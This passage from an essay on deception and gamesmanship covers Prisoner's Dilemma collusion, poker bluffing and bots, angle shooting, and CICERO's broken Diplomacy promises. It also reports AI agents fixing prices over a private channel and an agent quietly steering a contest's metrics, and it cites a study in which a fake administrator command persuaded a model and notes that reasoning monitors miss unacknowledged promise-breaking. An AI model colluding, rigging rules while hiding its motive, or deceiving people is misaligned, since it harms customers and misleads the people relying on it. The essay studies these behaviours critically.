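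One version of the competition added random errors, which could garble a password. If each move goes wrong with probability *γ* and each password has *L* moves, both passwords are free of errors with probability (1 − *γ*)^(2*L*), or about 23% for an error rate of one in ten and seven moves. The Southampton team therefore used an error-correcting code, a technique from telecommunications, so that a program could still recognise a seven-move password with one wrong move. This raised the chance of mutual recognition to about 72%.

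Southampton supplied 112 of the 223 entries, in four teams of 28, though Grossman (2004), in *New Tack Wins Prisoner’s Dilemma*, gave the number as 60. In the league without errors, Southampton programs took the top three places with 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 points, according to Slany and Kienreich, *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*. The best program from outside Southampton scored 100,611. Many of the Southampton programs that had sacrificed their own scores finished at the bottom. A Southampton leader program also won the league with errors.

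### Whether Southampton abused the format

The team did not cheat. Kendall told Grossman that the rules did not forbid the strategy, and the organisers had welcomed cooperating programs in the call for entries. The win also does not fit the definition of gamesmanship well, because the organisers had dropped the old custom of one entry each.

But the result gives little support to the idea that someone had finally beaten tit-for-tat, though people took it that way. The winning leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders, apart from its opening password and two conciliatory moves. It led because its teammates gave it points and kept its rivals' scores down. Kendall admitted that multiple entries made it hard to tell whether the strategy would beat tit-for-tat in the original format. John Quiggin, in a comment on Bertram (2004), *Iterated PD*, put "won" in quotation marks.

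The teams also distorted the ranking of everyone else. The best outsider was GRIM, which cooperates until its opponent defects once and defects from then on. Slany and Kienreich, whose own program finished seven points behind it, think GRIM did well because half the field consisted of Southampton programs. Most of these never stopped defecting against outsiders, so a program that stopped cooperating with them at once lost less than one that kept trying to restore cooperation. In a more ordinary field, their more forgiving program might well have finished ahead of GRIM.

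A large enough team could also have won the contest. Slany and Kienreich had submitted a team with 11,110 clones, but the organisers let only one of them play. They calculate that 100 more clones would have put them 43% ahead of Southampton's best program. The limit perplexed them because they had asked beforehand and understood that large groups would be allowed. The organisers had apparently welcomed teams without deciding how large a team could be. Jennings, who led the Southampton group, said afterwards that about 20 programs would have been enough to win.

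The best defence of the Southampton team is that Jennings was studying a different problem, how software agents could recognise each other and work together. Recognising a partner from a few unreliable moves is a technical achievement. Rogers and colleagues later tested small teams with a stronger code in simulated tournaments with errors. In teams of three or more, teamwork did more than transfer points to a leader. Even the team's average score was higher than the best rival's, because teammates could keep cooperating when errors had led other programs to retaliate against each other.

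The Southampton entries therefore solved a teamwork problem ingeniously, but their win was poor evidence about which single strategy plays best. The organisers are mostly responsible for that, because they changed the format but kept Axelrod's way of choosing a winner. Unlike Southampton's top entry, Eurisko's fleet needed no help from other entrants.

### Preventing and detecting collusion

For the second competition, in 2005, the organisers capped each institution at 20 programs and added a league for single entries. Many more researchers submitted teams, and in the main league without errors, members of different teams took three of the top four places. Southampton again won the league with errors. Other researchers proposed eliminating the lowest scorers after each round of the tournament, so that leaders would lose their helpers. This works moderately well without errors, but Rogers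 and colleagues found that with errors, their team's members usually scored too well to be eliminated. In one elimination format, teams of three or more won every simulated tournament.

Limits on entries also depend on knowing who submitted them. In 2004, Slany and Kienreich submitted extra programs under the name Constantin Ionescu, an invented student in Romania, and added spelling mistakes to the email to make it look authentic. The organisers did not notice. The pair called this a proof of concept, but it is harder to defend than Southampton's entries because it deceived the people who applied the rules.

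Organisers also can't identify secret teams just by looking for programs that give points away. In the single-entry league of 2005, Slany and Kienreich noticed that two of the lowest-scoring programs kept cooperating with the winner while it defected, and suspected a secret team. They then found that both programs treated Slany and Kienreich's own entry the same way, without any arrangement, and concluded that the winner was most likely innocent.

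They also proved that no general method can decide, for any two programs, whether one will eventually settle into defecting while the other cooperates. Such a method would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. The proof matters less for a real tournament, where the organisers can run a few hundred rounds and look at the moves, although they can't tell from the moves whether anyone planned them.

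### Collusion between present-day agents

The Southampton researchers designed their programs to collude, but the AI agents in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) worked out how to do so themselves. Three to eight agents played sellers in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price and each has a reason to undercut the others until the price falls close to cost. All paid the same wholesale price, and each was trying to maximise its own profit. When given a private channel, the agents began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

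Without communicating directly, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because competing shops also match prices. It would be stronger if the prices had stayed well above cost, but Anthropic does not report whether they did.

In both the private agreement and Southampton's scheme, supposed rivals cooperated at someone else's expense. But no agent in the private agreement sacrificed itself, since all of them stood to gain from higher prices. The losers would be customers, who are not players in the game. Antitrust law largely forbids such agreements between real companies, so an agent that fixes prices because its instructions cover only profit may break a law that is not among the game's rules.

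Anthropic links the collusion to how similarly its agents behave, but this similarity sometimes hurt them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

In another experiment, three copies of a model had conflicting orders to rewrite the same software in different programming languages. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to settle the conflict with a performance contest. One agent, whose language was Rust, looked for measures that the others would accept as neutral but on which Rust would probably win, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". It won, and the others gave way. This is closer to gamesmanship than anything Eurisko or the Southampton programs did, because the agent helped write the rules of the contest and hid why it preferred them.

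## Bluffing in poker

The agent that wrote in Rust misled others that expected a neutral contest, whereas poker players expect their opponents to mislead them. A player who never bluffs wins less against opponents who notice.

### Why a perfect player must bluff

Suppose Anna and Ben have reached the last round of betting with 100 in the pot. Anna's hand is equally likely to be a sure winner or a sure loser, and Ben can't tell which. She can bet 100 or check, which ends the hand. If she bets only her winners, Ben should always fold, and she wins only the 100 already in the pot. If she bets every hand, he should always call.

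When Anna bets, Ben can fold or risk 100 to win 200, the pot plus her bet. If a share *b* of her bets are bluffs, calling earns him 200*b* − 100(1 − *b*) on average. This is zero when *b* is one third, so he does equally well by calling or folding. He does better by folding if she bluffs less often than that, and by calling if she bluffs more often.

For a pot *P* and a bet *B*, the same condition is *b*(*P* + *B*) − (1 − *b*)*B* = 0, so the bluff share *b* is *B* / (*P* + 2*B*).

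Ben also has to mix calls and folds. Anna's bluff wins *P* when he folds and loses *B* when he calls. If he calls with probability *c*, a bluff earns (1 − *c*)*P* − *cB* on average, which is zero when *c* = *P* / (*P* + *B*). If he calls less often than that, Anna should bluff with all her losing hands, and if he calls more often, she should never bluff.

| Bet into a pot of 100 | Share of bets that are bluffs | How often to call |
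|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 67% |
| 100 | 33% | 50% |
| 200 | 40% | 33% |

Without bluffing, Anna would average 50 a hand, because she would win the pot half the time. If she bluffs at the right rate, betting all her winning hands and half her losing ones, she averages 75. When Ben calls at the right rate, which is half the time, her bluffs earn nothing on average. The extra 25 comes from the calls he now makes when she has a winning hand.

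Real hands are seldom certain to win or lose, and a weak hand can still improve before the last round, so the exact shares differ, but the reason for bluffing is the same.

When Anna bluffs and Ben calls at these rates, neither can do better by changing strategy if the other doesn't. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with each option equally likely. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* explains that in a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average if the players alternate seats. A player's exploitability is how much a perfect opponent could gain from her departures from equilibrium.

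Nobody can judge from one hand whether Moneymaker's bluff against Farha was sound in this sense, because the answer depends on how often he would have made the same bet with a better hand.

### Libratus and Pluribus

Researchers solved a simple form of poker first. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes a nearly perfect strategy for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. In the no-limit game, a player can bet any amount up to all her chips. The two-player version has about 10^161 decision points, too many for any computer to go through even once.

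Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus to play this version. It learned by playing against itself on a simplified copy of the game, starting with random moves and using no records of human play. At each decision, it calculated how much better or worse every other action would have done and added the difference to that action's running total, called regret. It then chose actions with higher regret more often.

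Bluffing emerges from this process without anyone programming it. If the program bets only with strong hands, the copy playing against it learns to fold. A bet with a weak hand would then win the pot, so the regret for not making such bets grows and the program starts to bluff. As bluffs become more common, the other copy learns to call, which makes bluffing less profitable. Over many simulated hands, the average strategy approaches an equilibrium. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm call bluffing "a necessary feature in any competitive-poker strategy".

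In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in two-player no-limit hold'em. The professionals split a $200,000 prize pool according to how well each did against the program. Libratus beat all four and won 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands overall, while strong professionals usually win about five. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

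Overnight, Libratus calculated better responses to the bet sizes the professionals used most. It mostly did not look for weaknesses in their play, because a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit an opponent becomes exploitable too.

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player poker in two experiments in 2019. In one, it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million. It won 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands, with a standard error of 2.5. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won 3.2 big blinds per hundred hands, with a standard error of 1.5. The copies could not deliberately collude, because they had no information about who their opponents were and did not adapt to them.

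With six players, following an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose, and the training method may not find an equilibrium. Pluribus still kept its bets balanced. After the first round of betting, it calculated before each move what it would do with every hand it could be holding, then played the move for its actual hand. Elias told Carnegie Mellon University that Pluribus's major strength was "its ability to use mixed strategies". Brown said the aim was to be unpredictable, according to Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*.

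Computing Pluribus's basic strategy would have cost about $144 at cloud prices of the time. The team published a detailed outline of the method but withheld the code, whose release could have spread superhuman bots through online poker (Scientific American's *Humans Fold*).

Superhuman poker programs have since become study aids. GTO Wizard, a poker training company, has one that computes near-equilibrium play during a hand. In 2022 the program beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands over 150,000 hands. Researchers have also returned to exploiting weak opponents, because a player who sticks to equilibrium wins less from their mistakes than it could. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes an attempt to train an agent to exploit those mistakes.

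### How language models bluff

Language models learn about poker from books, forums and commentary rather than from millions of practice hands. In 2025, nine of them played a five-day tournament, which OpenAI's o3 won with a profit of $36,691 in play money. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that most handled the game well but struggled with bluffing and basic maths. Rocking Robots' *LLMs sit down at the poker table and show their limits* warns that the 3,800 hands were too small a sample.

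Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, added two-player no-limit hold'em to its Game Arena in February 2026, and eight leading models played a three-day tournament. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents poker as a test of how models handle risk and uncertainty. But the models play each other, so a model can win with unsound bluffs if its opponents fold too often.

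*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models against a harder opponent, GTO Wizard's program, which plays a near-equilibrium strategy. Each model played 5,000 hands, and all of them lost. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per hundred hands after an adjustment for luck, while GPT-4 lost 136.

GPT-5.3 bluffed poorly in at least one common situation. When its opponent raised before any shared cards had been dealt, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands and called with almost all the others. An observant opponent could fold whenever GPT-5.3 re-raised, just as Ben should if Anna never bluffs. GTO Wizard's program doesn't adapt to its opponents, so one that adapted could probably have won even more.

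The models tend to reason about the hand they have, whereas Pluribus considered every hand it might have had. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) similarly points out that a model can give a plausible reason for a single bet while bluffing too often or too rarely overall.

Models also have trouble randomising in simpler games. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests them on matching pennies, in which one player wins if two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The payoffs were uneven, so the right mix was usually not half and half. Even when the models could use a randomising tool, an opponent who knew their habits could have beaten the equilibrium payoff by about 4 to 14% against four of them. Against two others, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. One reason is that the models did not always use the tool. Gemma 4 used it for 98% of its decisions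 in one setting but only 7% in two others.

*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) scored bluffing separately from winning. Seven models played 1,000 hands against one another, and another language model judged whether their bets with weak hands were intentional. The score also depended on whether the bluffs suited the situation and worked. Grok 4 had the highest bluffing score, but Claude Opus 4.6 won about four times as many chips. In an earlier test against GTO Wizard's program, Grok 4 lost 60 big blinds per hundred hands, hardly better than the 65 lost by a program that always folds. The formats differed, but the results suggest that bluffs that work against other language models may not work against a strong opponent.

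Some apparent bluffs are mistakes rather than attempts to mislead, though an opponent can't tell the difference. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, that correctly reasoned that it should fold a ten and a three, but then raised. Claude Opus 4.6 once held three fours but described its hand as a king and queen with no pair.

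Models play poker better with expert guidance. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gave them advice written by experienced players for the current situation, including when to bet for value and when to bluff. This cut GPT-5.5's losses to GTO Wizard's program from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per hundred hands. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may now be smaller.

### Why few people object to these bluffs

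Poker players all expect bluffs, are free to bluff themselves, and have agreed to risk the chips in front of them. They can also protect themselves without detecting individual bluffs. If Ben calls half the time, Anna can't profit by bluffing more. Someone who relies on a friend's false directions has no such defence.

These conditions don't make the contest equal. A beginner may accept the stakes without realising how badly he is outmatched, and a program like Pluribus can exploit the rules of poker better than almost any person. But that is an objection to the mismatch in skill rather than to bluffing, and it would apply equally if the stronger player won by knowing when to fold. The conditions also don't automatically apply to business, which people sometimes compare to poker, or to games where players make promises in words.

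### Acts that poker players condemn

Angle shooting means exploiting procedure or an opponent's confusion to gain an unfair advantage. In an example from Card Player's *angle shooting in poker*, a player facing a $100 bet says "I guess I call" and reaches for his chips without picking any up. His opponent takes this as a call and shows a pair of kings. The first player then says he was only thinking aloud and folds his pair of nines.

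In the best-known case of angle shooting, Ivan Freitez announced a raise with a full house, then pretended he had meant only to call. The raise was binding, and the apparent mistake made his hand look weaker than it was. Sports Central's *On Angle-Shooting in Sports* (2023) distinguishes angle shooting, which affects the play, from breaches of etiquette such as celebrating a home run too much.

Bluffs and angles can both create false impressions. A bluff misleads an opponent about cards, which the game is designed to hide and players have agreed to guess about. An angle misleads him about whether someone has called, what a player meant to do or whose turn it is. Everyone needs to know these things for the game to work, and players haven't agreed to guess about them.

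Card Player says that angle shooting is rarely cheating under a strict reading of the rules. Most of it is therefore gamesmanship, though an official may still penalise it, especially where tournament rules put fairness above technicalities. Intent is hard to prove. At a recent World Series of Poker Main Event, a player who had gone all in with two aces thought he heard his opponent call, and showed his hand. The opponent, who had two kings, had only asked for a count of his chips. An official let the hand continue without a penalty, and she folded. The poker site PokerSkill, which shares its name with Li and colleagues' system, says in *angle shooting in poker* that nobody cheated, but an angle shooter could cause the same confusion on purpose.

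A player can defend herself against most angles by asking "Is that a bet?" before she acts, as Card Player advises.

In slow-rolling, a player who knows he has the winning hand delays showing it so that his opponent briefly expects to win. Players despise it, but the rules usually allow it. The betting is over, so the delay can't change who wins the pot. It is only bad manners unless the player hopes to upset his opponent for later hands, which makes it gamesmanship.

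Collusion in poker is cheating. Colluding players might tell each other their cards, avoid betting against each other, or deliberately lose chips to each other (chip dumping). Southampton's programs did something very similar when they sacrificed their own scores to raise a leader's, but the organisers of that tournament had invited teams, whereas poker players put up their money on the understanding that everyone plays alone. Ben's calculation also fails if a third player has secretly told Anna which cards he folded.

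Contests between AI agents don't always punish collusion. Softmax runs a poker ladder for language models and checks its six-player games for chip dumping and players going easy on each other. It reports what it finds but does not lower anyone's score. The scoring would therefore give an agent told only to maximise its score no reason to avoid these tactics.

Using an undisclosed bot against people is also cheating on sites that forbid bots, as major online poker rooms do. In *AI Poker Bots*, Patrickson discusses how poker rooms detect and ban bots, and how some operators run several as a ring. If the bots in a ring share their cards, they are also colluding.

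A bot at an online table may bluff exactly as Pluribus would. But the professionals who played Pluribus knew they were facing a program and agreed to it, while people at an online table have agreed to risk their money against other people. Pinheiro (2026), in *Poker AI*, thinks the question is now whether they can still be sure their opponents are human. Even a bot that loses money breaks the rule against automated play, though it does its opponents less financial harm.

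On a site with no rule against bots, a hidden bot would be gamesmanship if the players expected human opponents. Disclosing the bot would remove that objection, since anyone who didn't want to play it could leave. In November 2026, students built poker bots for a tournament at Harvard hosted by OpenAI, Sequoia Capital and Citadel Securities, with a $100,000 grand prize at the national final (Sreedhar (2026), in *Sequoia, OpenAI, and Citadel Host Pokerbot Tournament at Harvard*). The objection didn't apply there, because the contest was for bots.

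## Broken promises in Diplomacy and similar games

Players of the board game Diplomacy mislead each other in conversation, rather than through bets as in poker. Seven players each control a European power in 1901 and compete for 34 supply centres on a map. A player who takes 18 wins outright. Each turn, players talk privately in pairs, then all submit orders for their armies and fleets at the same time, so nobody can check whether an ally has kept a promise before acting on it.

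Diplomacy players need each other's help to make much progress. When equally strong units contest a region, neither side moves, so an attacker needs support from extra units, which often belong to another player. Players spend much of their conversation negotiating this support, or truces that free both sides to fight elsewhere. The rules don't bind them to any of these agreements. Meta AI, whose researchers built the best-known Diplomacy program, tells newcomers that players can "misrepresent their plans and double-deal".

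Experienced players know that promises get broken, but they don't lie all the time. The team behind the program, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, wrote that the best players lie very rarely because lying destroys the trust they have built. *It Takes Two to Lie* describes a dataset for which researchers asked players to label their own messages as true or false during the game. In one conversation, as an alliance breaks down, Italy lies about lying. The rules and customs of Diplomacy both allow an ordinary lie about one's next move, so it is neither cheating nor gamesmanship.

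Such a lie is still harder to guard against than a poker bluff, which a player can defend against without trusting anyone. A Diplomacy player who trusts nobody gets no support and usually loses, so she has to rely on other players who may be lying to her.

### How CICERO chose its words

In 2022 Meta entered a program called CICERO in an online Diplomacy league. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe its two main parts in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. A planner chose the moves, and the messages came from a language model trained on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games.

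The planner first predicted what every player would do, given the board and the conversations so far. It assumed that each player chooses a strategy *π* to maximise

*u*(*π*) − *λD*(*π* ‖ *τ*)

Here *u*(*π*) is the result the player can expect from strategy *π*, *τ* is how people usually play in that position after that conversation, and *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far *π* departs from *τ*. The larger *λ* is, the more the predicted players behave like typical people rather than pursuing the best result. CICERO could therefore use a promise as evidence without treating it as certain. If England promised to withdraw a fleet, *τ* shifted towards withdrawal, but the planner still took into account whether England would gain by staying.

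CICERO then chose its own orders and the orders it preferred for its conversation partner, from those the partner might plausibly agree to. The researchers called this pair of plans an "intent", and the language model wrote a message to fit it. For example, if the intent was for CICERO to move into Bulgaria with Italy's support, CICERO might ask Italy for that support. Filters then checked for messages that made no sense, contradicted the intent or would damage CICERO's prospects. CICERO recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message, and played the latest version at the end of the turn.

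To train CICERO's language model to match words to plans, the researchers labeled each human message with the plan behind it. They built these labels from games in which a lie detector classified the players' messages as sincere. Using the orders each sender went on to give as labels would have trained the model to lie, because people who are about to attack Belgium often write that they won't. During play, CICERO based its messages on the orders it intended to give that turn. Experts judged about 93% of a sample of messages consistent with the plan, even before filtering.

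This was a limited guarantee, because the planner set the intent only for the current turn and a model that imitated human players filled in later ones. A promise about next year was therefore a guess at what a person in CICERO's position would do. One of the filters also dropped messages that would make CICERO's intended move less valuable, such as a warning to the player it was about to attack.

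CICERO gave little weight to its promises when choosing moves. It picked the action *a* with the highest value of *u*(*a*) + *λ* log *τ*(*a*), where *u*(*a*) is the action's expected value and *τ*(*a*) is how likely a person would be to take it after the same conversations. A promise raised *τ* for the promised move, but *λ* was only 0.003. Suppose that after promising to leave England alone, people keep their word 90% of the time and attack 1% of the time. The second term then gives keeping the promise an advantage of 0.003 × ln(0.90 / 0.01), or about 0.0135. If *u* runs from 0 to 1, as the final score does, CICERO would attack whenever attacking raised its expected share of the score by more than about 1.4 percentage points.

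### Forty games against people who didn't know

CICERO played 40 games against 82 people between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Unless somebody won outright, the players shared the points in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each held. CICERO averaged 25.8% of the points and its opponents 12.4%, compared with an equal share of 14.3% in a seven-player game. It finished in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

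Nobody told CICERO's opponents that one of the seven players in each game was a program, although webDiplomacy, the site that hosted the league, notified users that it took part in AI research and that some game modes included AI agents. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as a person. They also expected disclosure to spoil the comparison, because some players in an earlier experiment without conversation had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. After the research ended, they told all the players and asked for consent to publish the conversations. Only one player had mentioned a suspicion, in a chat after a game.

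That is a reasonable way to run a test, but the researchers' explanation implies that players cared whether they were facing a program. Diplomacy's customs permit lies about moves, but they don't obviously permit giving players the false impression that an opponent is human.

One of CICERO's oddest messages falls outside those customs. After its systems went down for ten minutes during a game, a player asked where it had been, and CICERO replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, call this a bald-faced lie that may have increased the player's trust. CICERO's main safeguard compared messages with planned moves, so it could not check this one. The language model was probably imitating what people write when they come back to a game. Even so, it gave the player a false answer about something he had not agreed to be deceived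 about.

### The North Sea promise

Bakhtin and colleagues described CICERO as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Meta went further in a promotional video that used the words "fundamentally honest and fundamentally collaborative", as quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*. *Notes* also quotes Mike Lewis, one of CICERO's creators, who said the program was designed never to backstab intentionally, but that "sometimes it changes its mind".

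Park and colleagues found many deceptions in the game records that the CICERO paper had not mentioned. As Austria, CICERO attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement, and explained afterwards that it had expected Russia to betray it. As France, it agreed with England to keep troops out of a zone between them, then quickly proposed to Germany a joint attack on England.

The most serious example comes from the same game as that broken agreement with England. CICERO, playing France, first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack and that England thought it had France's support. CICERO won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

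Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that CICERO planned the betrayal before it made the promise, so it can't have promised honestly and then changed its mind.

One reply to the critics is that CICERO recalculated its plan after every message. It could have planned to join Germany, switched to defending England while talking with England, and then switched back, so that each message matched its plan at the time. Even its remark to Germany would have accurately reported England's belief, which came from a plan CICERO had since dropped. On this account, unlike a human liar, CICERO never kept to one plan while describing another.

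That is a real possibility for a program that replans so often, though it would be a weak excuse from a person. There are two other possible explanations. The language model may have contradicted the intent, as it sometimes did, and in a test the filter for such contradictions caught only 65% of them. The promise was also conditional on an invasion, so it may have concerned a later turn, for which CICERO had no plan of its own. The messages alone can't distinguish these explanations, but a log of the intent behind each message could.

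Under any of these explanations, CICERO misled England, whether or not it lied, because it did not warn England that the promise no longer held. A person who sincerely promises help and later changes his mind has not lied, but he misleads the other side if he stays silent while they rely on him. When CICERO planned an attack with an ally, its planner predicted the victim's moves by assuming that the victim knew nothing about the attack.

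### Two different complaints about CICERO

It is well established that CICERO deceived people during the game, but this is a weak criticism. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth, and they also count Pluribus's poker bluffs. England's player had entered a game in which allies betray each other and was free to do the same. Park and colleagues also say that an honest commitment must be upheld later, which seems too strict, because a player who gives fair warning before leaving an alliance hasn't deceived anyone.

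The complaint that Meta described CICERO wrongly is stronger, because people who read a scientific paper or watch a company's video have not agreed to be misled. The paper was more careful than the video, since it qualified the claim of honesty with "largely" and admitted that CICERO occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. But most people who hear that an agent is honest will expect it to keep its promises or say when it can't. Meta designed its safeguards only to make CICERO's messages match its plans at the time it sent them. The share of promises that CICERO kept would be a more useful figure, but neither Meta's consistency tests nor a set of striking examples can supply it.

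CICERO's deceptions may also have had little to do with its success, which seems to have come mainly from moving its units well. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games between CICERO and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. They translated messages into a formal notation for meaning to compare what players said with what they then did. CICERO consistently outplayed people but had difficulty with deception and persuasion. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) attributes its victories more to strategy than to communication, which still lagged behind that of human players. Although CICERO broke promises, these findings fit poorly with the claim by Park and colleagues that it was an "expert liar".

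Other researchers have since used part of CICERO to protect people from deception. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) takes the function CICERO used to estimate a move's value and uses it to judge whether another player's proposal is too good to be true.

### Punishing those who break agreements

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022), a study from Google's DeepMind, examines what happens when Diplomacy agents can break agreements. The agents could only propose and accept contracts about the next turn, such as an agreement not to enter each other's territory, and didn't converse in natural language. When the contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't.

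The researchers then made the contracts non-binding and added agents called "deviators", which could agree to a contract and break it on the next move. Even deviators that chose their moves by simple methods won almost three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

Once most of the other agents retaliated against anyone who broke a contract, however, simple deviators won less often than agents that always kept their word. When the researchers optimised a deviator to play against retaliators, it did best by breaking agreements very rarely. This deviator still had a slight advantage, and retaliating hurt the agents that did it, so a population of retaliators was not completely stable.

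The result supports the Meta team's remark that the best human players seldom lie. It also suggests why CICERO might break promises that a strong human player would keep. CICERO evaluated its messages only in terms of the current turn's moves, and did not model how they would affect its later relationships with other players. The league also hid usernames during games, so a player CICERO had betrayed could retaliate in that game but might not recognise CICERO in the next. Games stopped at the end of 1908, so nobody could punish a betrayal on the last turn, and an agent that kept its promises only to avoid retaliation would have no reason to keep them then.

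### Language models at Diplomacy

CICERO needed special training on human games, but general-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy from a written description of the board. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four models kept their promises when each played France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o identified France's promises, and another checked them against France's next orders. The share of promises broken ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. The table shows the share broken for each type of promise.

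| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. Incompetence probably explains part of the pattern. To keep a promise of support, a player has to write a valid order for it, and in the main benchmark the game software rejected 6 to 14% of the models' orders. The judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The judges were also imperfect, since three versions of the judge agreed on only 84% of a sample of 50 messages.

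Promises not to attack are better evidence, because keeping one takes restraint rather than skill. Kimi K2 broke these more than twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. If Kimi K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini 2.5 Flash, it would still have broken about 48% of them, so its high overall rate is only partly due to its many promises to join attacks, which all four models often broke.

Kimi K2 was aggressive towards weaker models but restrained when it faced stronger ones. A company that tested such an agent only against strong opponents might therefore underestimate how aggressive it would be towards weak ones.

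In another experiment, Duffy and colleagues had a model play Turkey when all six other powers regarded it as an enemy, and told it which method of persuasion to use. Mistral Small played those six powers. Lies improved a power's attitude toward Turkey 11% of the time. Messages containing a fake administrator's command to obey did so 31% of the time.

The researchers supplied the fake command, so its success doesn't show that a model would think of it or choose it. An opponent can weigh a lie about troop movements against the board and the liar's past conduct, but the fake command is meant to bypass that judgement by exploiting the way language models follow instructions. Diplomacy's rules don't mention such a trick, presumably because no human player would fall for it. Human customs give little guidance, though the closest comparison is angle shooting in poker, which players condemn.

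### Announcements that agents don't keep

In Diplomacy it is hard to tell a broken promise from a blunder. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested nine models on six simple games with known payoffs, in groups of three to five players. Each model received a prompt stating what it and the other players had publicly announced, then chose its real action in private. On average, models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

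Some broken promises hurt nobody. In the volunteer's dilemma, a player who volunteers gets nothing, while one who doesn't gets $1 if somebody else volunteers and loses $5 if nobody does. If two players have said they will volunteer, one of them can back out and gain $1 without hurting the others.

Other departures are selfish. In the public goods game, each player has five tokens and can put any number into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. In a group of three, a player who announces a contribution of five and then keeps the tokens gains 2.5, while the other two lose a total of 5. Models took 38.4% of their opportunities to gain at the group's expense, compared with 72.9% of those to gain without harming it.

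Calling these broken promises is a little unfair, because the models had not promised anything. The researchers assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices, and told the models to maximise their own payoff in a game with no later rounds. Shi and colleagues think a model that abandons an assigned commitment would probably also abandon one it made itself. That isn't obvious, since people often feel more bound by a promise they chose to make.

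The models' written reasoning is more worrying. Another model, GPT-5.1, rated it in 20,428 cases where a model had not done what it announced. For most models, the reasoning in the majority of these cases showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. Monitoring that searches agents' reasoning for talk of lying or betrayal would miss such cases.

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 GPT-5 mini agents play a shared-resource game on a network. Each agent built up industry and weapons and could attack its neighbours. All of them depended on a common biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out. Agents could also declare whom, if anyone, they would attack on the next turn. Across about 18,700 declarations, 44% were false when the prompt gave no permission to lie, and 65% were false when it did.

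As with CICERO, a mismatch between words and later actions could be a lie or a change of plan, so the 44% may overstate how often the agents lied. An agent might sensibly call off an attack, for example, if its target had armed itself in the meantime. The rise to 65% is better evidence of deliberate deception, since permission to lie shouldn't by itself make plans less stable. Most of the increase came from agents that named one target and struck another. These diversions doubled from 17% to 34% of declarations.

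About 0.4 to 2% of all declarations were promises of peace that the agent then broke by attacking. If agents seldom declared peace, they could still have broken a large share of those promises. In some runs, Bhandary and colleagues showed agents a record of how truthful each neighbour had been. The overall rate of false declarations hardly changed, but attacks after a promise of peace became rarer.

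## Feigned interest and false claims by bargaining agents

CICERO misled people about what it would do next. A bargainer can also mislead people by feigning interest in something worthless to it, so that giving it up looks like a concession. In 2017, Facebook researchers reported that programs they had trained to negotiate did this. One of the researchers, Mike Lewis, later helped create CICERO.

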